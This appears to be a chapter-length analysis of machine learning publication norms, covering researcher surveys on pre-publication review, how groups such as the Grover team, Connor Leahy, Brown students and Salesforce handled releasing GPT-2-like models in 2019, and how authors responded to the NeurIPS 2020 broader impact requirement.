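A small number of people, many of them well known, argued about GPT-2 in public. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much larger group. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. It ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, after the public argument and before OpenAI released the full model.

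Respondents said whether they agreed that machine learning research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review, in which an institution seriously discusses the ethical implications of publishing a piece of work. Of the 373 people who answered, 76 strongly agreed, 147 somewhat agreed, 72 somewhat disagreed, 54 strongly disagreed and 24 did not know. The paper reports 59% agreement, and about a third of respondents disagreed.

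The respondents were also less hostile to OpenAI than the reaction on Twitter might suggest. When asked how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, they ranked OpenAI among the more trusted technology companies, along with DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

Another set of questions concerned what researchers should share. Each respondent rated three items, chosen at random from seven, on a scale from 0 ("It doesn't matter") to 5 ("It must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that researchers are encouraged to share the item, and a 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to.

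| What researchers might share | Average rating | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 172 |
| Results | 4.63 | 174 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 161 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 153 |
| Code | 3.74 | 143 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 173 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 143 |

Of the respondents, 84% said that researchers must always share the high-level description, but only 22% said so of the trained model, which OpenAI had withheld. Most respondents therefore did not think OpenAI had broken an absolute rule.

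The other 78% may not have favoured withholding models. The average rating for a trained model was about halfway between encouraging researchers to share it and requiring a very strong reason not to. Respondents may also have been thinking of trade secrets or the inconvenience of hosting large files, since the question did not mention danger. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave trained models an average rating of 4.04, compared with 3.29 for Europe and 3.16 for North America, though no group had more than 45 people.

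### What the majority had agreed to

Zhang and colleagues defined pre-publication review for their respondents as a strong norm or policy of holding discussions about work that has some chance of adverse impacts. These discussions had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be capable of affecting real decisions, such as whether to publish parts of the research. Zhang and colleagues also told respondents to take into account the time this would require of researchers.

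The statement is more demanding than a vague endorsement of ethics, and a third of those who answered rejected it. But a laboratory could follow it and still publish everything, because the definition requires no outside reviewer and sets no level of danger at which a laboratory must hold back. OpenAI would have satisfied it by discussing GPT-2 for an hour, whether it then released or withheld the model, so both sides in the February argument could have agreed with the statement.

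Respondents' other answers also give no sign that supporters of pre-publication review were more willing to withhold research. People who thought AI safety research deserved higher priority were more likely to support review. If they had seen review as a step towards withholding more, they should also have given lower ratings on the sharing questions, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between the priority people gave safety research and their sharing ratings. The test is blunt, because it averages each person's three ratings and some of those concerned items that almost everyone wants to share.

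The question also measures only what respondents think institutions should do. It omits most of what makes a norm binding in Bicchieri's terms: whether respondents expected other laboratories to hold such discussions, whether they believed that colleagues expected it of them, and whether they would have criticised a group that refused. Zhang and colleagues did ask about personal action on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% of the 306 people asked said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on such weapons. The survey had no comparable question about an employer that released a dangerous model.

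The low response rate also makes the 59% figure less certain. Random sampling error is only about five percentage points either way, but the people who replied may have differed from those who did not. Zhang and colleagues checked this by collecting public information on 446 non-respondents. About 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of non-respondents, and 33% were PhD students, compared with 20%. Respondents also had a lower average h-index, which measures how much researchers publish and how often others cite their work. Senior researchers, who are more likely to decide whether a group releases a model, were therefore underrepresented.

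Of the 3,030 people contacted, 2,657 did not answer this question. If 48% of them would have agreed, support among all 3,030 would have been just over 49%, so a modest difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents would have been enough to remove the majority. Nobody knows whether non-respondents were more sceptical, but people who care about ethics and governance have more reason to finish a survey on the subject. The answers are good evidence that support for review was common in 2019, but weaker evidence that most authors at these conferences favoured it.

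### Guesses about colleagues

A researcher who privately favours caution may not act on it if colleagues seem to disagree, so mistaken beliefs about colleagues' views can prevent a norm from forming even when most researchers would welcome it. A survey can detect this only if respondents give both their own opinion and their guess about everyone else's.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022. It covered people who had written at least two papers for the main NLP conferences and journals in the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing from bands of twenty percentage points. One statement was that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that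 is easy to misuse.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| It is unethical to build and release an easily misused system | 59% | 57% |
| Ethical considerations can sometimes conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| Protecting authors' anonymity during review justifies limits on circulating papers | 63% | 51% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
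| Existing methods, enlarged, could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

The respondents badly misjudged one another's views on several subjects. Most strikingly, they expected almost half of their colleagues to hold a view about scale that only about one in six held. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion can create such errors. Critics of the anonymity rules, for example, had argued loudly on Twitter and may have seemed more numerous than they were. Those who publicly ridiculed OpenAI in 2019 may also have seemed more numerous than they were.

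On the release of easily misused systems, however, the researchers' average guess about their colleagues' views was almost exactly right. They were divided and, on average, knew it, so their failure to form a norm on this question cannot easily be blamed on pluralistic ignorance. If a large majority had privately favoured restraint while believing themselves alone, a reformer could have changed behaviour simply by publishing the survey.

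An average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong. In the survey, 41% of respondents agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average guess was close to that figure, yet 31% thought that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree. People act on their own estimates, so a norm could fail among those who guess too low even if others guess too high by the same amount. The survey also asked only about opinions. Someone may correctly believe that most colleagues think a release is unethical and still expect several of them to go ahead with it.

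A majority of 59% would in any case be far too small to sustain a norm of withholding. Suppose ten groups could each build a dangerous model, and each followed the opinion of one randomly chosen respondent. The probability that all ten would withhold it is 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5%. Even this is an overestimate, because it assumes that everyone who agreed with the statement would recognise the model as easily misused. Rao and Anandkumar, for example, could have endorsed the statement in 2019 and still called for the release of GPT-2.

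The survey sample has biases. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the publication requirement, about 5% of the 6,323 eligible. About 58% of respondents were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 37% had heard of the survey on Twitter. Women were more likely than men to agree with the statement on misuse (74% to 53%), so the overall level of agreement depends partly on who replied.

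### Opinion since 2022

Both surveys were finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of today's researchers entered the field later. The answers show what researchers thought while the norms were under discussion, and current opinion may be quite different.

Even OpenAI has been divided about releasing weights. In early 2025 Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on this, but that not everyone there agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025). Academics have a practical reason to favour release. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (July 2026), Artzi wrote that academics were cheering for open models because their research, including his own, depended on them. He still accepted that the security arguments for restricting access had some force. Anandkumar made the same point about academic access in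 2019, and it has grown stronger as training has become more expensive.

In November 2026, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. In 2019, by contrast, the best-known warning came from a company, and researchers elsewhere accused it of exaggerating. "Many" does not tell us what share of employees had these doubts, and the two companies are a small part of the field. The employees were also judging models they knew at first hand, so their doubts do not show that they would hold back a model because researchers elsewhere thought it dangerous.

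## Who held back models like GPT-2 and who released them

Between May 2019 and February 2020, at least ten groups outside OpenAI had to decide whether to release a large language model they had trained. Their decisions are better evidence than questionnaire answers of whether OpenAI's caution influenced anyone else, because keeping a model private meant giving something up and favouring caution in a questionnaire did not.

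### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released the smallest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report written mostly by OpenAI staff, gives the schedule.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the model released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The paper on GPT-2 |
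| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The final version of the report |

OpenAI first said the smallest model had 117 million weights and later changed the figure to 124 million. Some accounts also use the older figures of 345 million and 762 million for the next two sizes.

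In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision again in six months. It began to call the plan a staged release in May. Between releases, it watched online forums for signs of misuse and let four universities and institutes study the larger models. Its contract for such partners required them to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish on safety grounds.

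The schedule applied only to OpenAI's own files. Once another group put an equivalent model online, anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 could download that one instead, so the delay would work only as long as every other capable group held back too. Solaiman and colleagues write that before the announcement, OpenAI was unsure whether, or how quickly, other laboratories would build and publish similar systems.

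OpenAI had some reason to expect competition. In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post about a related method, Transformer-XL, and listed generating realistic long articles among its exciting uses. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that colleagues read the post and decided to announce their work first, because they expected Google to release its own in the usual way, which would have left OpenAI with nothing to withhold.

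### Grover

Grover, a close rival to GPT-2, appeared in late May. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had built this family of news-writing models in less than two months. Grover is easier to steer than GPT-2 because it writes an article to match details the user supplies, such as a headline and a web address. In the team's tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

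The Grover team did not publish its largest generator online. It published the smaller ones, the training code, and detectors of every size, adapted from the generators. Rowan Zellers, the PhD student who led the project, sent the largest generator to researchers who asked for it by email. He checked applicants by searching for their names online. Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that more than 30 research teams had received the model this way.

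Zellers disagreed with OpenAI about the danger. He told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers could not prepare defences against a model they could not study. He thought the detectors were enough protection and seems to have been willing to publish everything. But he had heard that some colleagues in natural language processing considered such models dangerous, and he held back because full release might "rub people the wrong way". He therefore did what other researchers thought he should do rather than follow his own assessment, as a norm requires.

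His restraint lasted less than four months. On 17 September the team let anyone download the largest model without applying, according to project notes preserved on Ecosyste.ms. The team explained that months had passed and other groups had already released large models, so it saw little harm in doing the same. Bicchieri's account predicts that people who prefer to comply only while others do will behave this way.

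The Grover team's restraint was partial even while it lasted. The team followed OpenAI's release schedule for models of each size, although a Grover model was better at producing fake news than a GPT-2 model of the same size. It also published the kind of training code that OpenAI had kept private, and other people soon used that code to build a copy of GPT-2.

Zellers was unhappy with his own procedure, which he called "completely unilateral", because the next group might choose quite different rules. He wanted the research community to agree on norms, and suggested that reviewers might examine a smaller model's code and then vote on whether its developers should release the larger one.

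### Connor Leahy

On 6 June Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 in about 200 hours of work. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already released a smaller version that was slightly larger than the model OpenAI had published in May, so he was ahead of OpenAI's release schedule before anyone tried to dissuade him.

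Leahy was drawn to replicating GPT-2 partly because of OpenAI's secrecy. He told Shevlane that the company had made the model into a myth and that it was "much cooler to do something scary". He also distrusted OpenAI, which he believed was hoarding information out of greed.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he announced his plan to release the model, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its policy director, and two researchers who had worked on GPT-2. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, including how Russia had used social media to spread disinformation when it annexed Crimea. Leahy liked the people he met and took the danger more seriously afterwards, but he still intended to go ahead with the release.

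Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does theoretical work on making superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing this model would do little direct harm, but that laboratories would one day build much more dangerous systems, and by then researchers needed to have learned to take their time without being punished for it. Leahy agreed at once. On 13 June he wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model, and that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when those concerns turn out to be wrong. He told Shevlane that he had not wanted to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm.

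This is the clearest example in the episode of someone withholding a model for the sake of a norm, but it is weak evidence that machine learning researchers already shared such a norm. Leahy was trying to help create an expectation that most of the people around him did not yet hold. The argument that persuaded him came from an institute devoted to AI safety. He thought that perhaps a majority of the people who replied to his announcement fully supported release. Zellers shared the announcement on Twitter as evidence against OpenAI's policy, since even an undergraduate could copy the model.

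He also had less to give up than he had believed. With OpenAI's help he tested the model properly, and he published the results in *Addendum* the same day he changed his mind. His model scored 109.47 on the LAMBADA test, where lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 8.63, and even the record it had broken was better than Leahy's score. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. One commenter in an online discussion of his essay called his gesture "purely symbolic".

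That judgement is a little harsh. Leahy believed he had found his model's faults and could easily correct them. He wrote that he was very tempted to go on but would hold back. He also thought someone else could use the flawed model as a shortcut to a better one. He gave up the chance to finish the project, though his decision did not keep a working copy of GPT-2 from the public.

### OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

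In August OpenAI listed "Coordination is difficult, but possible" as the first lesson of the experiment. OpenAI pointed out that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University announced that they had replicated the largest GPT-2 model. Their model, OpenGPT-2, scored slightly worse than the original on most tests and better than the second-largest GPT-2. It was the first model roughly as capable as the original that anyone could download.

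*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, argues that withholding a model protects the public only if copying it takes rare expertise. Two master's students who had never worked on language models had copied GPT-2, so the paper reasons that a great many others could too. It also argues that defenders need large models to detect machine-written text. The team built its version by altering Grover's published code to match GPT-2's training method, and kept most of Grover's settings. Without that code, they would have had much more to work out for themselves.

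Gokaslan and Cohen did not discuss their plans with OpenAI's policy team, but they wrote to GPT-2's authors several times with technical questions and received no answer. Solaiman and colleagues later complained that OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had progressed, yet these replicators had contacted OpenAI themselves. A reply would have given the company a chance to make the argument that had changed Leahy's mind. That argument might well have failed, since the two students had set out to show that the policy did not work.

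The software company Salesforce released CTRL in September, with 1.6 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-2. Users could choose the style of its output, including that of an online forum for conspiracy theories. After February, some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be of much use to propagandists, a difficulty that CTRL partly removed.

Salesforce's researchers argued that releasing their language model would let others reproduce their results and study defences, and that voluntary moratoriums by scientists could not prevent misuse. According to Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, the company consulted the Partnership on AI and outside members of its ethics council. It did not contact OpenAI's policy team. It asked users not to promote violence or hatred with the model, though its researchers admitted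 that this request had no legal force.

In releasing CTRL, Salesforce broke the norm if researchers were supposed to withhold large text generators until OpenAI released its own, but followed it if they were supposed to consider the risks seriously before publishing. Solaiman and colleagues mention the decision to publish as an example of a company trying out the Partnership's review process. Most respondents to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had endorsed discussing risks in this way, and CTRL shows that a group could do so and still release its model.

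### Companies that kept models private

Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI program and was publicly committed to open software, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after the February announcement. In May it said that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that the company expected OpenAI to release one soon anyway.

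AI21, an Israeli company, fits the definition of deference best. In 2019 it announced a text generator and released only a version the same size as the GPT-2 and Grover models already available. It said people were overestimating the danger of fake news, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It still limited its release out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter, writing that "we are following their lead regarding release policy for now".

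NVIDIA may have kept the weights of its Megatron model private for fear of bad publicity, but it also had more commercial reason to publish the training code than the weights. It sells the processors on which people train such models, and its head of research has said that part of his organisation exists to create demand for those processors. The code made replication easier by showing users how to divide the training of one huge model among many processors. Gokaslan told Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high school student could train a model like GPT-2.

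Facebook's motives are harder to judge. In June, researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion weights for a paper on detecting machine-written text but did not release it. In July, Facebook also withheld Pluribus, a program that played poker better than any human, reportedly because people could have used it to cheat online. OpenAI had not warned about poker, so Facebook evidently could withhold a program on its own judgement of the risk.

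A few days before OpenAI published the full GPT-2, Microsoft researchers posted a paper presenting a chatbot model called DialoGPT. They released the model without the small piece of code that turns its predictions into replies, and warned that it might produce offensive text. The omission was hardly an obstacle, since one of the researchers linked to substitutes written by other people. Google and Microsoft each held back a model after the full GPT-2 was public, so neither was waiting for OpenAI to release it. In January 2020 Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, citing unsolved problems of safety and bias. A month later Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion weights, but did not release the weights. A senior OpenAI employee attributed Microsoft's decision to worries about text generation.

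Shevlane could not get interviews with the people behind these later projects. A company that has paid to train the largest language model yet announced has a commercial reason to withhold it, whether or not it is concerned about misuse, so we cannot tell from the decision whether caution or self-interest mattered.

| Group | What it did | Motive | Contact with OpenAI | What the decision indicates |
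|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Withheld its larger model | Fairness to OpenAI; expected a short wait | None known before the decision | Deference at low cost |
| Grover team | Withheld its largest model but shared it by email, then released it | Did not want to offend colleagues who saw a danger | None before the announcement; discussions later | Partial deference, then release once others had done so |
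| Leahy | Planned to release, then withheld | To support a norm for future systems | Emailed OpenAI and had an hour-long call | Deference, though his model was weak |
| Facebook and Harvard | Withheld a model for research on detection | Unknown | None known | Unclear |
| AI21 | Released only a small version | Respect for colleagues, despite doubting the risk | None known | Deference |
| NVIDIA | Published code, withheld weights | Publicity, according to an OpenAI employee; sales of processors | None known | Mainly self-interest |
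| Brown students | Released an equivalent model | To show that copying was easy and to help detection | Technical questions, which went unanswered | Defection |
| Salesforce | Released a slightly larger model | Reproducibility and research on defences | None with the policy team | Defection after an ethical review |
| Microsoft | Withheld code for one model and the weights of another | Offensive output; worries about text generation | Its responsible-AI office was in touch with OpenAI's policy staff | Caution or self-interest |
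| Google | Withheld a chatbot | Safety and bias | None known | Caution or self-interest |

Of the ten, Hugging Face, AI21 and Leahy deferred fairly clearly, and the Grover team did so for a while. Most contact with OpenAI came too late to affect anyone's decision. Solaiman and colleagues thank Zellers, Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen for comments on drafts of the report, but only Leahy had discussed his plans with OpenAI's policy staff before he decided.

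### Google's free computing

Grover, CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Leahy's model were all trained on Google's cloud computing service. Google rents out time on chips it designs, called TPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's processors. Programmers have to tailor the code for a large model to one kind of chip, so researchers who start with code written for TPUs have a reason to keep renting them. Google gave researchers free access to TPUs through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme.

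Leahy had nearly abandoned his project because the chips he was using had too little memory. When the programme's staff asked for his opinion of the service, he mentioned that he was trying to build GPT-2 and would need a much larger cluster, and they gave him one. He estimated that the computing was worth about $43,000, and he spent between €600 and €800 of his own money.

Gokaslan and Cohen applied through the programme's website without success, then reached its head through someone at their university. They used about $500,000 worth of computing, but Gokaslan said most of it was wasted because they trained ten versions and the first was the best. A single run cost about $50,000, and he thought someone could train such a model for less than $10,000 by letting it run for over a month. The students first published the $500,000 figure, then removed it because it made replication look far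 more expensive than it was.

Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for Google's TPU chips. For a time it was much easier to train such a model on TPUs than on NVIDIA's chips, and Google wanted papers that showed this. NVIDIA responded with its Megatron code. But the programme's staff asked the students to release their model quietly, because they didn't want newspapers to report that Google was handing out dangerous computing power.

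Google's researchers withheld a chatbot in January 2020 over safety concerns, but the company's cloud staff had already helped outsiders train the models that undermined OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. A norm among researchers could not have prevented that help, because the cloud staff were trying to win customers.

The subsidy probably made replication faster, but it was not essential. Gokaslan had a friend at a start-up with unused Google credits, and Zellers put the cost of training the largest Grover model at $35,000, which a well-funded laboratory could have paid itself. The price was also falling. Clark (2024) estimated in *Import AI 375* that a model that might have cost $100,000 to train in 2019 would cost no more than $500 five years later. On those figures, OpenAI could have delayed the spread of GPT-2 but not prevented it.

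### How long the delay lasted

Shevlane calls staged release a partial success. He estimates that someone with bad intentions would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. That range fits the release dates of the rival models. The Grover team began sharing its largest model, with only light checks, a little under four months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenGPT-2 appeared after six months and CTRL after seven.

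Solaiman and colleagues describe OpenAI's nine-month delay in publishing its largest model. The public could download an equivalent model from 22 August, 189 days after the delay began on 14 February. OpenAI withheld its own model for another 75 days, more than a quarter of the full period.

In November OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule to give researchers an example of a complete staged release. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI also reported that releasing the full model added little risk. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the version released in August 6.72, and the version released in May 6.07. Most of the increase came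 with the August release, which OpenAI made before anyone had published an equivalent of the full model.

Solaiman and colleagues present cooperation more favourably than the individual cases support. They name Grover, Hugging Face, AI21 and Leahy as examples of caution. But the Grover team gave its largest model to more than 30 groups and published the code behind OpenGPT-2, and Leahy had no working equivalent to withhold. Only Hugging Face and AI21 remain as examples, and both released smaller models or demonstrations in the meantime. OpenAI designed the experiment and had an interest in its success, though their report does mention the releases by Salesforce and the Brown students and acknowledges that determined groups could replicate GPT-2.

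The best evidence for OpenAI's side comes from groups it did not name. If more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August and none had published the result, several laboratories were holding back without announcing it. OpenAI said its conversations with these groups were difficult because they involved proprietary systems, which suggests that some were companies protecting their products. Outsiders cannot tell how many groups were deferring to OpenAI and how many would have kept their models private anyway.

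Clark defended the policy in 2019 but later came to think it had backfired. He suspects that fewer groups would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. Leahy's attraction to a forbidden model supports this view, as does the Brown students' wish to test the policy. CTRL and Grover are less convincing examples, because both teams were also trying to make text generation easier to control and might have built their models anyway.

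Even if Clark is right about the number of copies, the policy still delayed access. Immediate release would have let anyone download the full GPT-2 on 14 February, but instead they had to wait until August. The damage he describes was to the chances of establishing a norm, because some researchers treated a request for restraint as a challenge.

Solaiman and colleagues expected the delay to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skill, since governments could train their own models. On the forums that OpenAI monitored, some such people discussed misusing GPT-2 after the February headlines, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The delay obstructed these less skilled people, but few of them seem to have been trying to misuse the model.

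### Why companies found it easier to hold back

Of the seven companies in these cases, all but Salesforce withheld a model or part of one. The only university group to train a true equivalent of GPT-2 released it. The cases are too few for a statistical comparison, but Shevlane gives two reasons to expect companies to withhold models more often than university groups do.

Companies have an authority over publication that universities mostly lack. Large industrial laboratories review their papers before submission, and everyone knows that managers can block a paper, although they seldom do. Nobody at Brown had comparable authority over Gokaslan and Cohen, and a public release could only help two students starting their careers.

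Companies also employ people whose job is to consider the risks of their products. OpenAI's policy team led the staged release, and its staff knew their counterparts at other companies. Lawyers and press officers have their own reasons to fear a dangerous product. OpenAI's public warnings about text generators gave these employees an argument to use inside their own companies. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had "changed the press dynamics", so that a laboratory could no longer expect purely enthusiastic coverage of a new AI system.

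A large company can hold back a model without its researchers' agreement, so these companies' decisions are better evidence that a few employers responded to the same pressures than that researchers had formed a binding norm. The decisions by Hugging Face and AI21 are stronger evidence of such a norm, because each cited an obligation to colleagues at another laboratory.

Managers can use the same power for other purposes. Google's internal review process, which let it hold back a risky chatbot, also let it obstruct a paper on the risks of large language models. In 2020 reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher, to hold off publishing the paper. The company said the paper did not meet its standards, while many outsiders suspected it wanted to suppress criticism. Gebru left in the dispute.

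## How authors received the 2020 broader impact requirement

GPT-2 forced about a dozen groups to decide whether to release a model. In 2020 NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers and asked everyone who submitted one to discuss the harm their work might do. Most of these researchers had no dangerous model to withhold, so their answers show how ordinary researchers behaved when asked to think about consequences.

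### From a blog post to a conference rule

The idea for the requirement came from *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a proposal first posted on a blog in March 2018. Its twelve writers belonged to a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They complained that computing papers routinely advertise benefits to society and almost never mention harm, as if medical researchers reported a treatment's benefits but not its side effects.

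They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all reasonable effects, good and bad, and support their claims with citations. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

Hecht and colleagues urged reviewers to start the practice with the next paper they were assigned and to cite the blog post as justification. If enough reviewers had done so, the practice could have become a social norm that researchers enforced among themselves. Instead, in February 2020, the NeurIPS program chairs instructed authors to adopt it.

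NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to write a statement on their work's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

NeurIPS (2020) relaxed the requirement in its answers to authors' questions. Authors could write that the discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The organisers also promised not to reject any paper solely because of its broader impact section. They supplied a sentence for theoretical papers, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", and an outline for other authors to complete.

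| | Hecht and colleagues | NeurIPS in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to discuss harm | Authors of all papers and grant proposals | Authors of all submissions, unless the work was very theoretical or general |
| Standard | Rigorous argument with citations | A section that reviewers would mark as adequate, inadequate or partly adequate |
| Penalty for a poor discussion | Reviewers should insist on a better one | No rejection on this ground alone |
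| Work likely to do more harm than good | Publish it, but judge researchers on their choice of projects | Possible rejection under a separate ethics rule |

The exemption for general work is hard to justify, because a general method can have large effects even if its generality makes them difficult to predict. A cheaper way to train neural networks, for example, could be useful in hospitals, advertising and surveillance.

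The instructions also changed during the year. In February Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said that the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). In later answers to authors, the conference told them to include the statements in their submissions so that reviewers could see them.

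### First reactions and a survey of authors

Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained to colleagues that the policy would trivialise important issues. He thought that specialists in ethics or social impact should do this work, and that the conference's corporate sponsors should have to describe their own effects on society. Joe Redmon, who created a widely known system for detecting objects in images, replied that he had given up computer vision research because of what it might do to the world. He added that almost no work on face recognition would be published if researchers took its broader impact seriously.

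Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute told VentureBeat that the requirement was a step in the right direction. She argued that AI research reaches products so quickly that researchers ought to think about how people will use their work. In her view, researchers who leave this to specialists misunderstand their responsibility.

Others expected the statements to be poor but welcomed them anyway. In a comment on *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (Ofer, 2020), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Gordon Seidoh Worley predicted that some authors would write "extra fluff sections" to pretend they cared about safety. But he thought the requirement might gradually make such concerns normal in the field.

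Abuhamad and Rheault, who both worked at the Montreal company Element AI, asked researchers about writing a statement in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). They circulated an anonymous questionnaire through Slack channels, email lists and social media, and 50 people answered. About 37 of them (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

The great majority of these authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half did not find it challenging. About 84% wrote it without help from outside the team. More than 75% believed the statements did not influence the decision on their paper, and almost 90% did not know how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 43% were confident theirs met the requirement.

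Some respondents were scornful of the broader impact statement. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another described the statement as a further burden on overworked researchers. Supporters valued the thinking it required, and one said it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

Of the respondents, 56% said "broader impact" was not the right way to frame the requirement, and 44% said it was. If all 50 people answered, the split was 28 to 22, and three changed answers would have produced a tie. Answering no also did not necessarily mean opposing the requirement, since respondents could have rejected the framing because they wanted a narrower, tougher question about misuse or because they wanted no question at all.

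The survey cannot show what most authors thought. Its 37 submitters chose to take part, in a year when NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions, and people with strong feelings had the most reason to answer. Abuhamad and Rheault collected no demographic information and did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general. Their results do show that some researchers felt contempt, some were indifferent and some were sincerely interested, and suggest why many statements were short.

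### What the authors wrote

The statements themselves are much better evidence, because every accepted paper has one. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted them from all 1,898 papers and published them as a dataset. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as an attempt to meet the requirement, and read the 361 shorter ones to decide which authors had in effect opted out, for example by writing that the section did not apply.

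By this measure, 1,713 papers (90%) contained a real statement and 185 (10%) did not. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, compared with 191 words in the example NeurIPS had given authors. How much authors wrote depended strongly on their subject.

| Main subject | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
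| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Differences between universities and companies were small. Authors opted out of the requirement in 11% of purely academic papers and 7% of purely industrial ones, but the second figure represents only eight papers.

Some statements read only "Not applicable". The fullest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed how people might misuse the model, whether it treated different groups fairly, and how much energy it used. The paper credited those who had analysed threats and fairness, which for some was their main contribution. Few other teams had anyone they could assign to this work. Many authors wrote a short paragraph, sometimes with little substance. One paper acknowledged that its method "brings risk" but did not elaborate.

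Ashurst and colleagues also counted positive and negative words. The average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and only 37% of statements contained any synonym of "limitation". They acknowledge that the method is crude. An author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, but the count would miss it.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the study, the most common concerns were bias (24% of the sample), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), followed by the environment and interpretability (10% each) and labor (6%). Nanayakkara and colleagues also examined how specifically authors described consequences and how much certainty they expressed. Some authors left out negative effects, denied that there were any or mentioned them only briefly. Others discussed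 only what their work would do for their own technical field.

These percentages show which subjects authors mentioned, but not how carefully they thought about them. A single sentence warning that biased data can produce biased results counts as much toward the figure for bias as a page of analysis.

### What the 90% measures

The 90% figure understates formal compliance with the rule. All 1,898 papers had some kind of statement, and the rule allowed authors to write "not applicable" if their work was theoretical or very general. Opting out was most common in theory and optimization, where authors had the clearest right to do it. Authors whose work had an obvious application ignored the instructions if they wrote "not applicable", but nobody has counted how many of the 185 opt-outs were of this kind.

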